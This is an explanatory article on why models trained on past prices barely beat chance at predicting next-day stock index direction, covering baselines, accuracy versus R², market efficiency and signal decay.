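# Why models trained on past prices barely beat chance on next-day market direction, and how to evaluate and trust them

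## What next-day direction models predict and what counts as chance

A next-day direction model takes a stock index's price history up to today's close and predicts whether the index will close higher or lower tomorrow. These models range from simple regressions to large neural networks, and they often predict the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. On days outside the training data, they are usually right only a little more than half the time. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) reports about 51% accuracy for a strong model on daily US stock returns. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) reports an average of 50.08% across nine kinds of neural network on hourly prices.

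Weinberg (2025), in *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Ensemble Learning for S&P 500 Directional Prediction*, describes a fairly typical set-up. At the close of trading, a small neural network receives 27 numbers for each of the last five days. Weinberg computes them from past prices: daily returns, the variability of returns over the last 5, 10 and 20 days, the price change over 3, 5 and 10 days, several moving averages, and chart indicators such as the relative strength index, which compares recent gains with recent losses. One less typical input is a "sentiment" score from a simulated quantum circuit, which is itself computed from recent returns and their variability. The network uses these 135 numbers to estimate the probability that the index will close higher the next day, and it predicts "up" if that probability is above one half. The actual outcome is up if the next day's close is higher than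 today's, and down if it is equal or lower.

Other researchers use different inputs or forms of output. Saidd's networks use the raw opening, high, low and closing prices and the trading volume. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) combines today's close with three price indicators and five economic series, including the US central bank's policy rate and the VIX, an index of expected market swings. Rahimikia and colleagues use past returns as the basic input and forecast tomorrow's return, taking the sign of the forecast as the predicted direction. In every case, the inputs may include only information available to a trader at today's close. Letting later information into the inputs or the test procedure is called leakage, and even a little can raise a score far above what the model could achieve in use.

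### Returns and how to score a forecast

The return is the percentage change in price from one close to the next, and the direction is the sign of the return. If an index closes at 5,000 today and at 5,025 tomorrow, the return is 0.5% and the direction is up. Some studies adjust this return slightly. Rahimikia and colleagues, for example, add dividends and subtract the day's risk-free interest rate, so a stock that gains less than the interest rate counts as down.

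A return is a sign multiplied by a size, and a pure direction model predicts only the sign. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, roughly the size of an ordinary day's move. For the S&P 500 it is about 1% a day, though it varies a lot. In *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns*, Brou and Luger (2026) model sign and size separately on monthly US data, on the grounds that changes in volatility carry information about the odds of a rise.

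Accuracy, also called the hit rate, is the share of days on which the predicted direction was right. It gives a correct call on a day that moved 0.05% the same weight as a correct call on a day that moved 3%. Where a model forecasts the return itself, researchers also report R², which takes size into account. Rahimikia and colleagues compute it on new data as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared returns).

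The denominator of R² is the squared error from forecasting a zero return every day. An R² of 0 therefore means the model does no better than that forecast, and a negative R² means it does worse. A model can predict the direction correctly and still score badly on R². If it forecasts a 5% rise and the market rises 0.5%, the direction is correct, but the error is 4.5 percentage points, nine times the error of a zero forecast.

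The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation between forecast and realised returns. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. It must be calculated from returns, not prices, because any model that roughly copies today's price will produce forecasts that correlate closely with tomorrow's price. Sitaula and Opitz found a correlation of 0.9973 between tomorrow's closing price and today's, because an index rarely moves far in a day.

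The Sharpe ratio measures how much a trading rule earns relative to its risk. It is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. It is usually reported per year, so a ratio calculated from daily returns is multiplied by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year. For example, a rule that earns 0.04% a day above the risk-free rate, or 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), with a daily standard deviation of 1% has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.63. Most published Sharpe ratios for these models come from a backtest, a simulation of the trading rule on past data.

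### The networks

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the input days in order and carries a set of numbers, its memory, from each day to the next. At each step, learned "gates" control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new day to add, and how much to pass on to the prediction. Sitaula and Opitz, like Weinberg, give their LSTM five days at a time.

A transformer, the design behind large language models, processes the whole window at once. Its central operation, attention, compares each position in the window with the others and uses learned parameters to compute how much each one contributes to the result. A day from three months ago can therefore affect the forecast directly, without passing through a memory that has been overwritten on each of the sixty trading days since.

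Time-series foundation models, mostly transformers, are designed and trained much like language models. The developer trains one large network on many unrelated series, and users apply it to their own. Chronos, from Amazon, rounds each value to one of a fixed set of levels and processes the levels as a language model processes words, while TimesFM, from Google, works on short runs of consecutive values. Users can apply such a model without further training (zero-shot use) or continue training it on financial data (fine-tuning).

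### Training, validation and test periods

Sitaula and Opitz divide their S&P 500 data by date. They fit the model's weights on a training period that runs from January 2006 to about September 2021, some 3,840 trading days. They hold back the last tenth of this period for validation, which they use to compare settings such as the learning rate and to decide when to stop training. They use the test period, about 966 days from September 2021 to July 2025, only for the final score. They also rescale the inputs using averages and standard deviations from the training data alone, because an average over the full sample would give the model information about later days.

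The order of the dates matters when splitting prices into training and test sets. Researchers in many other fields shuffle their examples first, but shuffling prices would let a model train on Friday and then be tested on the Thursday before.

A single split still tests one model, fitted once, on one stretch of history. In a walk-forward test, the researcher refits the model repeatedly over time, using only data from before each prediction. Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, refits daily for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Each day's prediction uses a model trained on all earlier days, and that day is then added to the training data. This repeats for 800 trading days. Refitting a large network every day takes a lot of computation, so Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, uses longer steps for TimesFM. The first round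 trains on 2005 to 2019, validates on 2019 to 2020 and tests on 2020 to 2022. Two further rounds each lengthen the training period by two years and move the validation and test periods forward to match.

### Why chance is not 50%

Many studies measure models against a coin toss, which is right half the time whatever the market does. Weinberg, for example, compares the models' accuracy with a 50% random baseline. But share prices have risen over the long run, with modestly more up days than down days, so a rule that predicts "up" every day, without looking at any data, is right more than half the time. According to Crestmont Research's *Stock Yo Yo* (2025), the S&P 500 rose on 53.7% of trading days from 1951 to 2024, which is how often the always-up rule would have been right.

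The share moves about, and over short periods it moves a lot, as Crestmont Research's counts show:

| Period | Up days | Best fixed rule | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–2024 | 53.7% | always up | 53.7% |
| 1970s | 51.3% | always up | 51.3% |
| 1980s | 53.0% | always up | 53.0% |
| 1990s | 53.7% | always up | 53.7% |
| 2000s | 52.3% | always up | 52.3% |
| 2010s | 54.9% | always up | 54.9% |
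| 2019 | 59.7% | always up | 59.7% |
| 2022 | 43.0% | always down | 57.0% |

An accuracy figure therefore means little without the share of up days in the same test period. A score of 55% would have beaten both fixed rules by a wide margin in the 1970s, but in 2019 it would have been almost five points worse than always predicting up.

A model's edge is its accuracy minus the accuracy of the best fixed rule on the same days. Suppose a model scores 53% over 1,000 days, of which 540 were up. Always predicting up would have scored 54%, so the model's edge is −1 percentage point, even though it beats chance by three points if chance means a coin flip.

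A model with no information can reach 53% accuracy by predicting "up" more often than "down". If the market rises on 54% of days and the model predicts a rise on seven days out of eight, chosen at random, its expected accuracy is 0.875 × 54% + 0.125 × 46% = 53%. Training can easily produce this bias, because favouring the more common outcome reduces the error on the training data.

A model with a negative edge may still have learned something. Suppose another model is right on 53% of up days and 53% of down days. It has the same accuracy and the same edge of −1 point as the random caller, but its calls contain some information. Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates on up days and down days, distinguishes the two models. The random caller scores 50%, as does any fixed rule, while the informed model scores 53%. For this reason, *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived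 Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) reports balanced accuracy alongside a comparison with the majority-class baseline, the machine-learning term for always predicting the more frequent direction.

Cheung's headline measure, excess accuracy, differs from the edge only in that it always subtracts the always-up score, even in a period when the market mostly fell. Over long tests of a stock index, the two are normally the same. They can differ widely in a year like 2022, when a coin toss would have had an excess accuracy of +7 points and an edge of −7. A fair objection to the edge, the stricter measure, is that nobody knew in January 2022 that "always down" would win. Still, a score of 50% in such a year doesn't show that a model can distinguish up days from down days, though comparing it only with always-up would suggest that it can.

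The accuracy of always predicting a rise moves further above 50% as the forecast horizon lengthens, because over months the upward drift is larger relative to the daily noise. Cheung's project began with a fine-tuned TimesFM that seemed to be right about 80% of the time. When Cheung recreated the conditions on a full set of stocks, at a horizon of 128 trading days, the always-up rule scored 70.4% and the model 62.6%. *A Hybrid LSTM-XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (2026) reports accuracy of 57.0% at 30 days and 64.4% at 90 days, both below the share of periods in which prices rose. At one day, using 50% as the baseline distorts the comparison by only a few percentage points, but the margins reported for next-day models are also that small.

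### Other baselines

Repeating yesterday's direction is the simplest rule that uses any data. If the S&P 500 rose on 53.7% of days and each day were independent of the last, two consecutive days would match 50.3% of the time (0.537² + 0.463²), so the rule should be right about half the time. Over Chen's 800 days, which end in March 2024, it scored 50.25%, against 52.57% for always-up and 49.94% for random guesses. Portnaya (2026), in *The Bounce Has No Direction*, examined SPY from 1993 to June 2026 and found that consecutive days moved in the same direction slightly less than half the time. The paper gives 49.6%, but its test statistic implies about 49.1%; chance could explain either figure's difference from 50%. Betting on the opposite of yesterday would have scored between 50.4% and 50.9%, still below the long-run figure for always-up.

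The no-change forecast sets tomorrow's price equal to today's, so it predicts a return of zero. It doesn't predict a direction, so it has no directional accuracy to compare. It serves as a baseline for models that forecast prices or returns, and Sitaula and Opitz treat it as the minimum that any short-horizon forecast must beat. Its R², by the formula above, is zero. Sitaula and Opitz call this forecast "persistence", while Cheung calls it a "random walk" and uses "persistence" for repeating yesterday's direction.

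Logistic regression on the same inputs provides a baseline for testing whether a neural network's extra complexity improves its predictions. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of a rise. Every study should include this comparison because more complex models can do worse. In Chen's results, logistic regression was right on 71.09% of days, while the best of three more complex models, all built from many decision trees, was right on 61.20%. Those figures are for an easier task than next-day prediction, because Chen's models also receive the day's opening price and predict whether the same day's close will be above the previous day's. Part of the move has already happened by the time the market opens.

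## Why competition between traders removes most of the signal in past prices

Traders can study the same price history as any model, and when they trade on a pattern they weaken it. Suppose an index stands at 5,000 shortly before today's close, and a certain run of daily returns has been followed by an average rise of 0.5% the next day. Traders who know this expect a price of about 5,025 tomorrow, so they buy today, which pushes today's price up. Once it reaches 5,020, the expected gain is only 0.1%. If buying and then selling costs 0.1%, traders can no longer expect to profit from the pattern, so they stop buying.

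Most of the rise now comes before today's close. Only the last 0.1% remains for a model to predict between today's close and tomorrow's, while prices ordinarily swing by about 1% a day.

A pattern that predicts a fall should shrink in the same way, because traders can sell short (borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less). *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory* objects that selling short was harder than buying. Under the New York Stock Exchange rules it describes, the lender of the shares kept the proceeds and paid no interest on them, so a small predicted fall wasn't worth trading. The objection is weaker for an index, because traders can sell index futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date) without borrowing shares.

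### What the weak form of market efficiency claims

Samuelson (1965), in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Take a futures contract on wheat, and let S be the price of wheat on the day the contract ends. Suppose traders set today's futures price P₀ equal to their best estimate of S, given what they know today, and do the same tomorrow with P₁. Then

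E[P₁ | today] = E[ E[S | tomorrow] | today ] = E[S | today] = P₀.

The expected price change is zero because traders who expected to raise their estimate tomorrow would already have a reason to raise it today. Only news can therefore move the price, so price changes are uncorrelated with earlier ones. Samuelson then replaces the zero expected gain with a constant average percentage gain, which suits shares better because investors want a reward for holding them. Competition doesn't remove this gain, so the always-up rule can keep scoring above 50%.

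Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, calls a market efficient if prices "fully reflect" the available information. He sorts tests of efficiency by the information they use. Weak-form tests use only past prices, semi-strong tests add other public information, such as company earnings, and strong-form tests check whether anyone profits from private information. A model trained on an index's own history is therefore a weak-form test. Sitaula and Opitz's model also uses economic series, so it goes slightly beyond a weak-form test.

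To make the definition testable, Fama compares the return r with the return that investors require for the risk, given the information Φ that they have. In an efficient market the difference averages zero whatever Φ contains:

E[ r − E(r | Φ) | Φ ] = 0.

In the weak form, this means that no trading rule based on past prices has an expected return above the required one.

This claim is weaker than the random walk model, in which each return is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. Efficiency restricts only the average return. The size of price swings can follow a pattern, and so can the return investors require. If they demanded a higher return after a crash, past returns would help predict future ones even in a perfectly efficient market. Fama thinks changes in the required return are trivial for stocks over a day, a week or a month, compared with everything else that moves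 prices. But anyone who tests for efficiency has to assume something about the required return, and a test that rejects efficiency may only show that the assumption was wrong.

Market efficiency limits directional accuracy indirectly, because competition removes only the patterns that traders can profit from. Suppose tomorrow's return has a 60% chance of being +0.4% and a 40% chance of being −0.6%. A model that has learned these odds can predict "up" and be right 60% of the time, but the expected return is zero (0.6 × 0.4% − 0.4 × 0.6%), so traders have no incentive to act on the pattern and remove it. Daily index returns are close enough to symmetric that reliably predicting their direction would usually be profitable, so competition limits accuracy there too.

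### Why some signal should remain

Fama described full efficiency as an extreme hypothesis that he did not expect to be literally true. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, argued that it could not be true when information costs money. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could earn a return on research, so nobody would pay for it. But then prices would reflect no research, and someone could profit by doing some.

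In their model, the return on a risky asset has two parts, u = θ + ε. A trader can pay c to learn θ before trading, but nobody can observe ε. Traders who don't pay see only the price. Informed traders buy more when θ is high, which raises the price and reveals some of what they know. But random changes in the asset's supply also move the price, and uninformed traders can't tell the two causes apart.

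As more traders pay for θ, the price reveals more of it and the advantage of paying shrinks. The market settles where paying and not paying are equally attractive. Grossman and Stiglitz solve the case in which returns are normally distributed and all traders have the same constant aversion to risk, a. As long as some traders pay and others don't, the balance is at

Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac).

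The numerator is the uncertainty of a trader who sees only the price, and the denominator is the uncertainty of one who has paid for the information. Rearranging shows that the information can explain a share 1 − e^(−2ac) of the variance that remains once the price is known. When 2ac is small, this share is about 2ac, so doubling the cost of the information roughly doubles the signal left over.

The amount of random supply does not affect this balance. More of it makes θ harder to infer from the price, but that makes knowing θ more valuable, so just enough extra traders pay to learn it to cancel the effect. These results hold exactly only in the special case, since Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove the general version and offer it as conjectures. The formula also covers only the cost of information, and trading costs leave a further margin, like the 0.1% in the example above.

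The daily closing prices of a large index are about the cheapest financial data available, and anyone can download software to fit a model to them. If competition between traders removes signal, very little should remain in these prices. More should remain in data that are expensive to collect, or in the prices of assets that are expensive to trade.

### How far prices depart from a random walk

Early tests found correlations between successive daily price changes, but they were too small to use. Fama studied the thirty stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average from about the end of 1957 to September 1962 and found an average correlation of 0.026 between one day's price change and the next. The correlation was positive for 22 of the stocks and more than twice its standard error for 11, so chance alone probably doesn't explain these results. But even a correlation of 0.06, more than twice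 the average, accounts for only 0.36% of the variation in the next day's change.

He also reviews tests of "filter" rules, which buy after a price has risen by a set percentage from a low and sell short after it has fallen by the same percentage from a high. Very small filters, of 0.5% to 1.5%, beat buying and holding before costs, but they traded so often that fees of about 0.1% per round trip, the minimum even for exchange members, eliminated the advantage.

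Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, found much larger departures from a random walk in weekly returns. Their test divides the variance of two-week returns by twice the variance of one-week returns. This ratio is 1 for a random walk and 1 + ρ if consecutive weekly returns have a correlation of ρ. For an index that gives every US stock the same weight, the ratio over 1,216 weeks from 1962 to 1985 was 1.30, which implies a correlation of 0.30.

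Part of this correlation could come from stale prices. If a small company's shares don't trade today, its recorded price doesn't react to today's news until tomorrow, which makes the index appear to continue in the same direction. Lo and MacKinlay calculated that if 10% of stocks failed to trade on a given day, this would create a weekly correlation of only 0.021. Even an unrealistic 50% would create a correlation of only 0.17.

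They don't conclude that the market was inefficient, since the return investors required may have varied. The departure from a random walk was also much smaller among large companies than small ones, and large companies matter most for predicting a large index. In an index weighted by company value, the departure came mainly from the first half of the period. When returns were measured over four weeks, the test generally didn't reject the random walk.

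Individual stocks showed a slightly negative correlation on average, although indexes of those stocks showed a positive one. Lo and MacKinlay suggest that a movement common to all stocks persists from week to week, but that company-specific noise hides it in any one stock. In an index, much of that noise averages out.

Daily index returns once showed some persistence as well. Baltussen, van Bekkum and Da (2018), in *Indexing and stock market serial dependence around the world*, studied 20 indexes in 15 countries, using data that began as early as 1951 and ran to 2016. For decades, the average correlation between one day's return and the next was around 0.05. The table compares this with the correlations from Fama and from Lo and MacKinlay. The last column gives each correlation squared, which is the R² of the best straight-line forecast from the previous return.

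| Returns | Period | Correlation with previous return | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 large US stocks, daily (average) | 1957–1962 | 0.026 | 0.07% |
| 20 stock indexes, daily (average) | 1951 to the 1980s | about 0.05 | 0.25% |
| Equal-weighted US index, weekly | 1962–1985 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Smallest fifth of US stocks, weekly | 1962–1985 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Largest fifth of US stocks, weekly | 1962–1985 | 0.14 | 2% |
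| 625 single US stocks, weekly (average) | 1962–1985 | −0.03 | 0.09% |

The correlation between successive daily index returns began to fall in the 1980s, turned negative during the 2000s and was still negative in 2016. Baltussen and colleagues link the change to the growth of index futures and index funds. These products help news reach all the stocks in an index at once, which removes the earlier positive correlation. They also let bursts of buying or selling in the futures spill over into the stocks, whose prices later move back. Evidence from Japan supports this explanation. After trading in Nikkei futures began, the correlation fell more for stocks whose weight in the Nikkei 225 was larger than their company's value would justify.

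Baltussen and colleagues calculate that a strategy that bet against the S&P 500's recent moves would have had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 0.67 after March 1999. This is evidence against the idea that competition removes all of the signal. But a trader in 1999 who relied on the published research would have wrongly bet that the moves would continue, and a network trained on the earlier decades would have learned the same wrong pattern.

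Over several months, the evidence again points to persistence, at least in how stocks perform relative to each other. Shares that have recently done well tend to keep doing better than others, a pattern called momentum. Over about a month the opposite holds, and the previous month's worst performers tend to beat its best. In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, Laguerre (2026) traces this short-term reversal to work by Fama in 1965 and notes that R² in return prediction rarely exceeds 5%, even in studies that use economic data as well as prices.

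### What happens when traders learn of a pattern

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested whether publishing a pattern in stock returns weakens it. They collected 97 variables that published studies had linked to later stock returns, including momentum. For each variable, they simulated a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the worst. They compared the portfolio's returns during the years the original study covered, between the end of those years and publication, and after publication.

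The portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month in the original samples. Returns were 26% lower between the end of those samples and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Readers of the published article can't have caused the first drop, so McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper limit on the effect of patterns that appeared in the original samples only by chance. They attribute the further 32 percentage points to traders who had learned of the patterns.

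Other results fit that reading. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks involved, and short sellers focused more on those with poor predicted returns. Returns fell less for stocks that were expensive to trade, as one would expect from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument. There is also some evidence that returns fell more for variables built only from prices and trading volume, the kind of input that next-day direction models mostly use.

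Even so, the average pattern kept more than a third of its original return, and McLean and Pontiff could reject the hypothesis that returns had vanished altogether. They cite a follow-up study in which momentum returns rose after publication, an exception to the decay. They studied only which stocks do better than others, not the timing of the market as a whole, so their results apply to index direction only by analogy.

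It is unclear how much of the decay comes from trading. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, by the fund manager CFM, finds that the loss of Sharpe ratio after discovery is five percentage points larger for each later year of publication. Faster competition would produce this trend, but so would researchers increasingly searching through many variables until one works. The other important predictors of decay in CFM's analysis point to this searching. The 58% is therefore a more reliable measure of how much a published pattern weakens than of how much traders removed.

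Andrew Lo, who had helped to reject the random walk hypothesis in 1988, later proposed the adaptive markets hypothesis. On this view, a market's efficiency varies with how many traders compete for a pattern, how profitable it is and how quickly they learn. Traders put money into a profitable pattern until it stops being profitable. Some of them then leave or fail, and the pattern may return.

Hedge funds went through part of this cycle before 2007. CXO Advisory, a site that reviews investment research, summarises Khandani and Lo's *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), a study of strategies that bought recent losers and sold recent winners. Profits from these strategies had fallen steadily since 1995, arguably because more and larger funds were pursuing them. By 2007, a fund needed 4.5 times as much leverage (borrowed exposure) as in 1998 to earn the same average daily return.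 In one week that August, several such funds suffered unprecedented losses. Khandani and Lo hypothesise that one or more large portfolios had to sell quickly, which moved prices against everyone holding similar positions.

The adaptive view fits the change of sign in daily index returns better than a fixed degree of efficiency does, but it is hard to refute because it allows a pattern to fade, persist or come back. If the view is right, the relation between a forecasting model's inputs and returns can change after training, a problem known as drift.

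### Why volatility stays forecastable

The size of tomorrow's move is much easier to predict than its direction. Fama noted that large daily price changes tend to follow other large changes, while their signs look random. He suggested that traders can't always judge important news precisely at first, so the price sometimes moves too far and sometimes not far enough, and the large corrections that follow can go in either direction. This pattern contradicts the random walk model but not market efficiency.

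When traders can predict that the market will rise tomorrow, they compete to buy today, which raises today's price until the expected gain is gone. A forecast that tomorrow will be turbulent gives them no reason to buy the index rather than sell it. Some investors may reduce their holdings, and today's price may fall a little, but neither response prevents the turbulence.

Traders can bet on volatility with options, contracts that become more valuable when investors expect larger price swings. If everyone expects a turbulent week, competition among traders raises option prices until the forecast stops earning money. The forecast can still be correct, because a high option price doesn't by itself prevent the turbulence. The VIX, for example, is a public volatility forecast calculated from option prices.

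Knowing the volatility helps only slightly in predicting direction. Suppose daily returns are normally distributed with an average of 0.04%. The chance of a rise is then 53.2% when volatility is 0.5%, and 50.8% when it is 2%. Brou and Luger's monthly models use this link between volatility and the chance of a rise. In this daily example, the best prediction is "up" in both cases, so the volatility forecast improves the stated probability but doesn't predict direction more accurately than always predicting "up".

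### Why stronger AI need not raise accuracy for long

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, prices reveal more of traders' information when that information gets better at the same cost or cheaper at the same quality. A stronger AI model might do either. The information explains a share 1 − e^(−2ac) of the variance that remains after accounting for prices, and this share depends on the information's cost but not its quality. If every trader can buy a better AI model at the same cost, the share doesn't change. If AI makes the analysis cheaper, the share falls.

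A firm that gets a better model before its competitors do can profit until they catch up, and it may keep its advantage longer if its data or methods stay private. A tool that everyone can use gives no such advantage. The same reasoning applies to tests on old data. When a network built in 2026 is tested on prices from 1995, those prices reflect only the tools traders had in 1995. The network may find patterns that were real then but disappeared once other traders had comparable tools.

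Küçükoğlu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Beat the Random Walk?*, also cautions that even when an AI agent can detect a pattern in prices, trading costs, changes in market conditions and the agent's own limits may keep it from making money.

Forecasting world events differs from forecasting prices because a good forecast of an election or a court ruling usually doesn't change the outcome, whereas traders who act on a good forecast of tomorrow's index move today's price. For world events, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems.

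## How a weak signal becomes an accuracy just above 50%

Competition leaves little signal in past prices, and a weak signal produces an accuracy only slightly above 50%. The signal is the part of tomorrow's return that a perfect model could compute from today's inputs. The rest is noise, and no forecast based on those inputs can correlate with it. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, derive what this implies for the information coefficient (IC), the correlation between forecast and realised returns:

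IC = (correlation between forecast and signal) × √(signal's share of the variance of returns).

If the signal accounts for 1% of the variance, even a perfect model has an IC of 0.10. A model whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the signal has an IC of 0.05.

### From correlation to accuracy

Suppose that forecasts and returns are jointly normal and that both average zero. Then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(IC)/π.

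Wan and colleagues credit this result to Sheppard (1899) and prove it geometrically. First divide the forecast and the return by their standard deviations, which changes neither sign. Call the results F and R. Because they are jointly normal,

R = IC × F + √(1 − IC²) × W,

where W is standard normal noise, independent of F. Now plot each day as a point, with F on the horizontal axis and W on the vertical axis. The points spread out evenly in every direction from the origin, so the share of days in any wedge with its tip at the origin is the wedge's angle divided by 360°.

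The forecast F and the return R are both positive in one wedge of the plane. If the IC is zero, R equals W and the wedge spans 90°. A positive IC tilts the line R = 0 by arcsin(IC), which widens the wedge to 90° + arcsin(IC). Both are negative in an equal wedge on the opposite side. Adding the two wedges and dividing by 360° gives the formula. An IC of 0.05 tilts the line by less than 3°.

The table also gives the R² that a forecast can reach with the best choice of scale, which is the square of its IC.

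| IC | Best R² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 50.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.09% | 51.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 51.6% |
| 0.10 | 1.0% | 53.2% |
| 0.156 | 2.4% | 55.0% |
| 0.309 | 9.5% | 60.0% |

For small ICs, accuracy exceeds 50% by roughly a third of the IC. Doubling that margin requires doubling the IC, which quadruples the R². Fama found an average correlation of 0.026 between successive daily price changes in large US stocks, which would give an accuracy of 50.8%. Baltussen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 for stock indexes before the 1980s, which would give 51.6%.

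Reading the table from right to left gives a quick check on published scores. An accuracy of 55% requires an IC of about 0.16, and 60% requires about 0.31. Laguerre observes that R² in return prediction rarely exceeds 5%, including in studies with economic data and longer horizons. An R² of 5% corresponds to an accuracy of about 57%. A next-day model that scores well above 60% from past prices alone would need a signal far stronger than any of the daily correlations in the previous section.

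The formula assumes an average return of zero. When an index tends to rise, the same signal gives a much smaller improvement over always predicting "up". Suppose returns are normally distributed and the chance of a rise is 53.7%, the S&P 500's long-run share of up days. With an IC of 0.05, the signal outweighs the upward drift on only about 3% of days, and the best model predicts "up" on all the others, as the always-up rule does. Its "down" predictions are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so it beats the always-up rule by about 0.05 percentage points. An IC of 0.10 raises that margin to 0.8 points, and a full point requires an IC of about 0.11.

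Measured ICs can also vary a lot between periods. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026), which registered its tests in advance, reports results for one foundation model, Kronos-small. The daily rank correlation between its forecasts and returns was 0.133 in the validation period and 0.116 in a separate blind test. If these were ordinary correlations, they would imply an accuracy of about 54%. In the final hold-out data, the correlation was −0.008 for Nasdaq futures but 0.228 for S&P 500 futures. The study does not claim the S&P 500 result as a success, because it was one of four results examined after the main test had failed twice.

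### Why R² can be negative when direction is right more often than not

Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, considers a model that is right with the same probability p every day, whatever the size of the move. If the average move is m, the expected return in the predicted direction is

p × m − (1 − p) × m = (2p − 1) × m.

This is also the size of forecast that minimises squared error. Its R² is

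R² = κ(2p − 1)², where κ = (average size of move)² / (average squared move).

For normal returns, κ is 2/π, or about 0.64, so a model that is right 52% of the time can reach an R² of at most 0.10%. Zhang estimates κ from daily returns scaled by their forecast volatility, and gets 0.55 for the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow Jones index. With those values, the maximum R² at 52% accuracy falls to 0.09% and 0.08%, respectively.

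At 55% accuracy, Zhang's formula gives an R² of 0.64%, while the table above gives 2.4%. They differ because Zhang's formula assumes that the chance of being right doesn't depend on the size of the move. In the jointly normal model, the forecast gets the direction of large moves right more often. With an IC of 0.156 and daily volatility of 1%, it has the right sign on 50.6% of days when the index moves by 0.1%, but on 62.4% of days when it moves by 2%. Its larger forecasts are also right more often than its smaller ones, which raises R² further.

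Zhang considers this kind of skill rare in practice. Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from Bitcoin returns over 15 minutes and one hour in *Introducing the CZAR Loss*. Their models trained on squared or absolute error were right on 51.0% to 51.8% of all moves, but on only 47.3% to 49.9% of moves larger than one standard deviation. Models trained with the paper's proposed loss function, which penalises errors in the wrong direction more heavily, were right on 50.1% to 56.1% of the large moves. The standard errors are about two percentage points, so the individual differences are uncertain, but the results give little reason to assume that every model is more accurate on large moves.

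Under either set of assumptions, the best R² at 52% accuracy is well below 1%, so a small error in the size of the forecasts can make it negative. Suppose returns are normal with a volatility of 1%, and a model predicts the direction correctly on 52% of days. The average move is about 0.8%, so the best forecast is a rise or fall of (0.52 − 0.48) × 0.8%, or 0.032%. If the model forecasts a rise or fall of 0.2% instead, it gets the direction right just as often, but its R² is −2.7%. R² is negative for any fixed forecast size above 0.064%.

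Random variation in the forecasts has a similar effect. Pfeffer and colleagues calculate how accurate a noisy forecast has to be before its error is as low as that of a constant zero forecast. In their model, the forecast equals a fixed multiple of the actual return plus independent noise, and everything is normal. The required accuracy depends on how large the noise is compared with the returns themselves:

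| Standard deviation of forecast noise, relative to returns | Accuracy needed to match a zero forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.6% |
| 0.2 | 53.2% |
| 0.5 | 58.3% |
| 1.0 | 75.0% |

When the noise varies more than the returns do, no forecast of this kind can do as well as always forecasting zero. The thresholds are the same for any measure that depends only on the size of the error and increases with it, such as squared or absolute error. A model that is right on 56% of days can therefore score worse on these measures than one that predicts no direction. Training on them favours nearly flat forecasts, which are one of the two parts of what Wan and colleagues call forecast collapse.

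Even a well-scaled forecast can have a negative R² by bad luck, if its correct calls fall mostly on quiet days. The model that is right 52% of the time and always forecasts a move of 0.032% has about a 40% chance of a negative R² over 250 trading days and about a 31% chance over 1,000. When Zhang simulated forecasts with chosen accuracies on actual index returns, most of the negative R² values came from poorly scaled forecasts, but some came from forecasts with the best scale.

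A model with a negative R² may therefore still predict direction better than chance. The negative R² may come from badly scaled or noisy forecasts, or from an unlucky test period.

### How volatility makes direction slightly predictable

Direction can be predictable even when the expected return is the same every day. Christoffersen and Diebold (2006), in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*, show that this happens whenever the expected return is not zero and volatility is predictable. If the return is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

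probability of a rise = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With the previous section's average return of 0.04% a day, halving volatility from 1% to 0.5% doubles μ/σ and raises the probability from 51.6% to 53.2%. The upward drift is the same in both cases, but on a calm day there is less noise to outweigh it. If the average return were zero, the probability would be 50% at any volatility.

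The effect is stronger over longer periods. Over 21 trading days, roughly a month, the average return is 21 times as large, but the standard deviation is only √21, or about 4.6, times as large. The figures below assume constant volatility.

| Daily volatility | Chance of a rise over one day | Chance of a rise over 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 53.2% | 64.3% |
| 1% | 51.6% | 57.3% |
| 2% | 50.8% | 53.7% |

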